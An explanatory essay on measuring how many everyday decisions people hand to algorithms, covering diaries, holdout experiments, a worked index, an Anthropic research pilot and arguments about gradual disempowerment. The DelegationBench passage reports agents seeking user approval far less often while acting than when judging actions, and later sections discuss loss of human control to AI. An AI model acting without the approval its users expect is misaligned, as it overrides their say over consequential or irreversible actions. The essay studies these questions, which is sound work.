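No organisation seems to publish a yearly figure for the share of everyday decisions that people hand to algorithms. The best way to estimate it would probably start with a phone diary in which a random sample of people, prompted at random moments, record what they have just decided and how. Researchers would also need to run experiments in which they hide an algorithm's suggestions, because people can't reliably report what they would have chosen without them.

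### What a measure has to do

Measuring a share requires a defined total of decisions to divide by, such as all car trips or all purchases over £20. The definition and the method have to stay the same for years, or a change in the questions could look like a change in behaviour. The measure should also separate seeing an algorithm's suggestion from being influenced by it, which Amazon's 35% figure doesn't do.

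Finally, a measure should account for the stakes. *A guideline for understanding and measuring algorithmic governance in everyday life* (Latzer and Festic, 2019) gives the example of two technically identical algorithms, one recommending books and the other medical treatments. A plain count would treat them as equal. No single candidate in the table meets all four requirements.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Who holds the data |
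|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption and frequency | How many people use AI, and how often | Whether AI influenced a choice | Pollsters, AI companies |
| Range and share of tasks | How far AI replaces other ways of deciding | Algorithms people don't notice | Pollsters |
| Interviews, survey and tracking together | Noticed and unnoticed algorithms | Decisions made offline | Researchers |
| Random-moment phone diary | A share of all decisions | Rare, large decisions | Researchers |
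| Authority levels in chats | How much users ask AI to decide | What users do afterwards | AI companies |
| Overrides and edits | How often people correct software | Whether the correction was right | App companies, hospitals |
| Holdout groups | Choices the algorithm changed | Delegated choices that came out the same | App companies |
| Spending by agents | Money that software spends for people | Choices that cost nothing | Banks, shops, AI companies |
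| Unaided skill tests | What people can still do alone | How much they delegate | Researchers, schools |
| How often agents ask first | How much say software leaves the user | What happens in real use | Researchers |

### Counting users and uses

In *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning*, Breunig (2025) borrows four measures from the history of online shopping: adoption, frequency, the range of things people buy online and the share of all their purchases made online. The share of Americans who bought things online rose from 22% in 2000 to 79% in 2016, when 15% shopped online at least once a week. Breunig applies the same four measures to AI and adds "posture", meaning whether people avoid AI for a task, supervise its work or delegate the task completely.

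The frequency of AI use and the share of decisions handed to AI can change at different rates. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about 5 of the 50 things they buy in a month, and a year later about 10 of 100. Frequency has doubled, but the share is still 10%. The chatbot company would see only the doubling, because it has no record of the purchases people make without the chatbot.

Of these measures, posture comes closest to capturing delegation. Breunig recommends watching what experts delegate, since novices may delegate only because they can't supervise the work. That makes sense for judging what AI can do, but a measure of everyday delegation has to include novices, because most people are novices at choosing mortgages or interpreting symptoms.

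How often people use AI is a particularly poor measure of how many decisions they hand to it. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 87% used chatbots at least a few times a week, but only 45% asked for advice on personal decisions that often, and 12% never did. The 45% also includes everyone who asked for advice that often, whether or not they followed it.

A survey can ask about reliance more directly. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) asked people whether they relied on AI "for decisions and advice on important aspects of my life". Pollsters could repeat this question cheaply every year, and it covers only important matters. But it combines decisions with advice, so someone who consults a chatbot and then ignores its advice might also agree. The study also listed the question among possible harms of AI, which may have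 discouraged people from saying yes.

### Sampling decisions as they happen

Latzer and Festic propose combining interviews, an online survey and software that tracks people's internet use. Tracking can detect algorithms that people don't notice, while the interviews and survey show how people understand them and what else they might have used. The design covers four areas of life: social and political orientation, recreation, commercial transactions and socialising. These areas come from a survey of what Swiss people do online, so a count based on them would leave out offline decisions.

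Whether a diary includes those decisions depends on when people fill it in. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants completed a short form every time they used an AI model over four days, recording the request, the model they chose and their reasons. The forms provide a detailed list of uses, but they can't be used to calculate AI's share of decisions because participants didn't record the decisions they made without it.

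Experience sampling solves this by contacting people at intervals, whatever they are doing. To test how well people perceive their own phone habits, *Cyberoception* (2025) used an Android app that asked them about their phone use in the previous 30 minutes and recorded their actual use. A delegation diary could use the same design to ask which decisions people had made in the past half-hour, whether software had suggested or made any of them, and how carefully they had checked its output. Researchers could then check the phone's log for software that people forgot to mention, such as a navigation app.

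The diary would have to ask about every decision in the half-hour, because asking only for the latest one would overcount decisions followed by a long gap and undercount those made in quick succession. Someone who picks a film at eight and decides nothing else until ten would report the film whenever they were asked in those two hours, but each of twenty quick choices in a supermarket would be the latest decision for only a minute or so. Even when asked about every decision, people will forget some of the smallest.

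Even a large diary study would miss most big decisions. If 1,000 people each answered five times a day for a week, their answers would cover 35,000 half-hours, or about three years of one person's waking life. That would include many choices about music and lunch, but might not include a single choice of mortgage. A separate yearly survey would have to cover mortgages, job changes and serious medical decisions.

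### What company records could add

Researchers can sort chats by how much users let the AI decide, but the measured rate of delegation depends on the sorting rule. Sharma and colleagues instructed their rating model that a moderate case typically requires the user to ask what to do, and the AI to recommend specific actions, at least three times in one conversation. Someone who asks three such questions in three separate chats could fall below the threshold. A redesign that encouraged people to start new chats more often could therefore lower the rate even if they delegated just as much.

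*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests that organisations measure what fraction of certain actions AI tools start and how often people override them. The paper predicts that in organisations that make AI easier to deploy without strengthening human control, AI will start more actions and people will step in less. The same measures would work for households, for example as the share of purchases that an AI agent starts and the share of those that the user cancels or changes.

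The best evidence of an algorithm's influence comes from comparing people who receive its suggestions with a holdout group that doesn't. But repeating this comparison every year could mislead, because people in the holdout group might ask another algorithm instead. If more viewers start asking ChatGPT what to watch, hiding Netflix's suggestions will make less difference. Netflix's influence will then seem to shrink, even though people are choosing no more independently than before.

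*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) recommends measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision. Because consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, a complete record of agents' purchases would eventually cover many important choices and weight each by the amount spent. Banks would first need a way to recognise payments made by agents and to tell which purchases the shopper had already decided on.

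Researchers can run skill tests without any company's cooperation. Every few years, they could ask a new random sample of people to plan a route or compare two loans without software. A decline in scores would suggest that delegation is weakening these skills, though changes in schooling could also cause one. Steady scores wouldn't mean that delegation had stopped growing, because people can keep a skill they rarely use.

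### How often agents ask before acting

How AI agents behave also affects how much people hand over. If an agent stops asking for approval, its user delegates more without having decided to. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move an image to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, but deleting it permanently is riskier.

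The models asked the user less often when they carried out a task than when they only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the difference. It does show that a model's judgements about when to ask are a poor substitute for observing how often it asks while working.

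Rephrasing the question changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. Agreement with human judgement could also be misleading. A crude keyword rule matched the majority view of three human raters in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But when Pochampally changed one important feature of a scenario, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule's answer changed in only 9 of 48 cases. Pochampally therefore recommends reporting several results separately instead of combining them into one score.

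The benchmark can't show how often real agents should have asked, because the scenarios were invented and the three raters, all computer science students, often disagreed. When Pochampally gave three models explicit written rules, they followed the rules almost perfectly, so a user's own instructions could make a large difference.

Records of approval settings would be better evidence about people. Wheeler and colleagues suggest letting users decide when an agent must ask for approval. If companies offered such settings, the share of users who switched approval off for purchases or emails would be a direct measure of delegation. Researchers would have to exclude users who never changed the default, since otherwise a company could raise the figure simply by changing the default.

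### A worked index

The index below combines a diary with experiments. It is only an illustration, and the day, the scores and the weights are invented.

1. **Sample decisions.** Here the sample is ten decisions from one person's day.
2. **Score authority (a).** A decision scores 0 if no algorithm was involved, 0.2 if an algorithm informed it, 0.5 if it shaped it, and 1 if it acted or the person adopted its answer with little checking. A standing order would score 0, because the customer has already decided everything.
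3. **Estimate the chance that the algorithm changed the choice (p).** This comes from experiments on similar decisions. If hiding an app's suggestions changes the road on 20% of trips, every trip with the app gets 0.2.
4. **Weight by stakes (w).** The weight can be the same for every decision, the money at stake, or the person's own rating of importance from 0 to 10.

index = sum of (w × a × p) / sum of w

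| Decision | What the algorithm did | a | p | a × p | Money | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Nothing | 0 | – | 0 | £2 | 1 |
| Route to work | Picked the road | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | £3 | 2 |
| Lunch | Nothing | 0 | – | 0 | £7 | 1 |
| Music | Played the next songs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | £0 | 1 |
| Headphones | Chose and bought them | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | £90 | 3 |
| Whether to see a doctor | Gave advice | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | £0 | 8 |
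| Visiting a parent | Nothing | 0 | – | 0 | £48 | 6 |
| Film | Suggested titles | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | £0 | 2 |
| Mortgage | Explained interest rates | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | £2,850 | 10 |
| Bedtime | Nothing | 0 | – | 0 | £0 | 2 |

An algorithm played some part in six of the ten decisions, so exposure is 60%. With equal weights, the index is 1.92 / 10, or 19%. Weighting by importance gives 4.3 / 36, or 12%, and weighting by money gives £102.60 / £3,000, or 3%.

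Leaving out p and using equal weights gives 42%. This version measures how much the person handed over, whether or not the outcome changed, so it fully counts a driver who unthinkingly follows the app along their usual road. The version with p gives that driver little weight. Researchers should publish both, because they measure different things.

The weights also affect how much the index rises over time. Suppose that a year later an agent picks the mortgage, with a = 1 and p = 0.5, and nothing else has changed. The index rises from 19% to 24% with equal weights, from 12% to 25% when weighted by importance, and from 3% to 49% when weighted by money.

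No choice of weights is clearly correct. Weighting by money gives no weight to the decision about seeing a doctor, which could be the most serious of the day. Weighting by the person's own ratings avoids this, but someone who has left their savings to software for years may come to rate decisions about them as less important, which would lower the index as delegation became a habit. The authority scores are arbitrary too. If "shape" scored 0.8 instead of 0.5, the 19% would become 22%. An index like this would be most useful if researchers published several versions and kept the weights fixed from year to year.

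### What could spoil the series

Switching to a new classifier can create an apparent trend, as OpenAI's revised ChatGPT figures show. Researchers could measure this effect by running the old and new classifiers on the same chats. If the old one labels 10% of them as requests for a decision and the new one labels 13%, a three-point rise in the year of the switch is not evidence that people are handing over more decisions. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño set a good example with their index of work that agents could take over, which they publish openly in numbered versions, with margins of error and separate figures for partial and full delegation.

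People may also report more algorithm use in diaries, as in surveys, simply because they have become more aware of algorithms. Asking about named products and checking the phone's log would help, but the log records only that someone opened a shopping app, not which items the app left out.

The override rate can also fall either because the assistant improves or because its user becomes less careful. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 20 of them bad, and its user rejects 16 of the bad ones and 4 good ones. The override rate is 20%. A year later it is 12%, with the user still rejecting 4 good suggestions. The assistant may now make only 10 bad suggestions, of which the user rejects 8, the same share as before. Or it may still make 20 bad ones, of which the user now rejects only 8. To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge the quality of a sample of suggestions every year.

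Companies control most of the records and could stop publishing them or change the categories at any time. They may also prefer some results, such as high use when talking to investors and low dependence when talking to regulators. A series that relied on one company's continued cooperation would be fragile even if every figure were honestly reported.

### What outside researchers could study at Anthropic

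In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design and run their own studies of how people use Claude, and it published an account of the work. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

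The researchers wrote questions, such as what type of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy and for anything that might compromise user privacy, reveal confidential information or aid misuse, but had no other say in the findings. It altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mainly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards.

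The results were sensitive to how the researchers worded their questions, and nobody could read the conversations to check the answers. Anthropic's staff handle this by refining their questions for weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that because every new set of results needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but its users use chatbots more casually, so some questions that worked there produced misleading categories for Claude conversations.

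The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it produced. At least about a quarter of conversations must therefore have been both consequential and directed by the user. People would appear to hand over a great deal if we measured only the stakes, but little if we measured only who directs the work.

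To build a yearly series, outside researchers would need to ask the same questions every year and get access at several companies, since people who switch from Claude to ChatGPT would otherwise disappear from the figures. Researchers could check the labels on chats that volunteers donate, because they are allowed to read those. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and hasn't yet decided how far to expand it.

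### Why some researchers want such a series

The main argument for measuring delegation over the long term is that people could lose influence in steps too small to notice. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thinking. A government funded by income tax, for instance, can't neglect its citizens for long because it needs them to earn.

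If AI does more of the work and makes more of the choices, people have less influence through either. This can happen without any AI seizing power. Companies that keep humans in charge of every decision may lose out to faster competitors, and each person or firm that delegates may have a good reason to do so. The effects can also spread, because businesses that profit from automation can use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them.

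Some researchers want to detect early when people are losing influence to AI, but they leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss becomes critical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they have given up authority, and suggests using long-term studies to detect them.

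This argument is mostly about jobs and government, which a household diary wouldn't cover, and everyday choices are only a small part of it. A growing share of purchases and investments made by AI agents would be relevant, because people steer the economy partly through consumer choice. Choices of route or film matter much less.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as if it drove society by itself, and that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, although people interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes reject it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that economic pressure would also weaken the governments and cultures through which they might do so. Measurements over many years could help settle this disagreement, since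 Jedlička allows for reversals and sudden shifts, while Kulveit and colleagues predict a fairly steady loss of human influence unless people intervene.

Publishing the series could also change what it measures. Jedlička describes how economic indices and models can help bring about what they describe. A headline about rising delegation might make people more cautious, or convince them that everyone else already lets AI decide.

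Other critics question whether more delegation means less control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A driver who leaves the route to an app, for example, still chooses where to go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that delegation could build up into a permanent loss of influence, but only if people lost every realistic way of reversing it. A yearly measure should therefore also record how many people take decisions back after delegating them, and how hard they find it.

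In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. One risk, "loss of human agency and autonomy", included people delegating key decisions to AI. It was not among the five most severe, which averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy.

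The experts may have been unusually worried, because many volunteered for the study and they rated only risks in their own fields. But Saeri and colleagues point out that the severity scale may suit weapons and cyberattacks better than gradual social change, which could have lowered the rating for lost agency. The category also covers both people who choose to let AI make key decisions and AI systems that take control from them, so we can't tell from the rating how much the experts worried about the first group.
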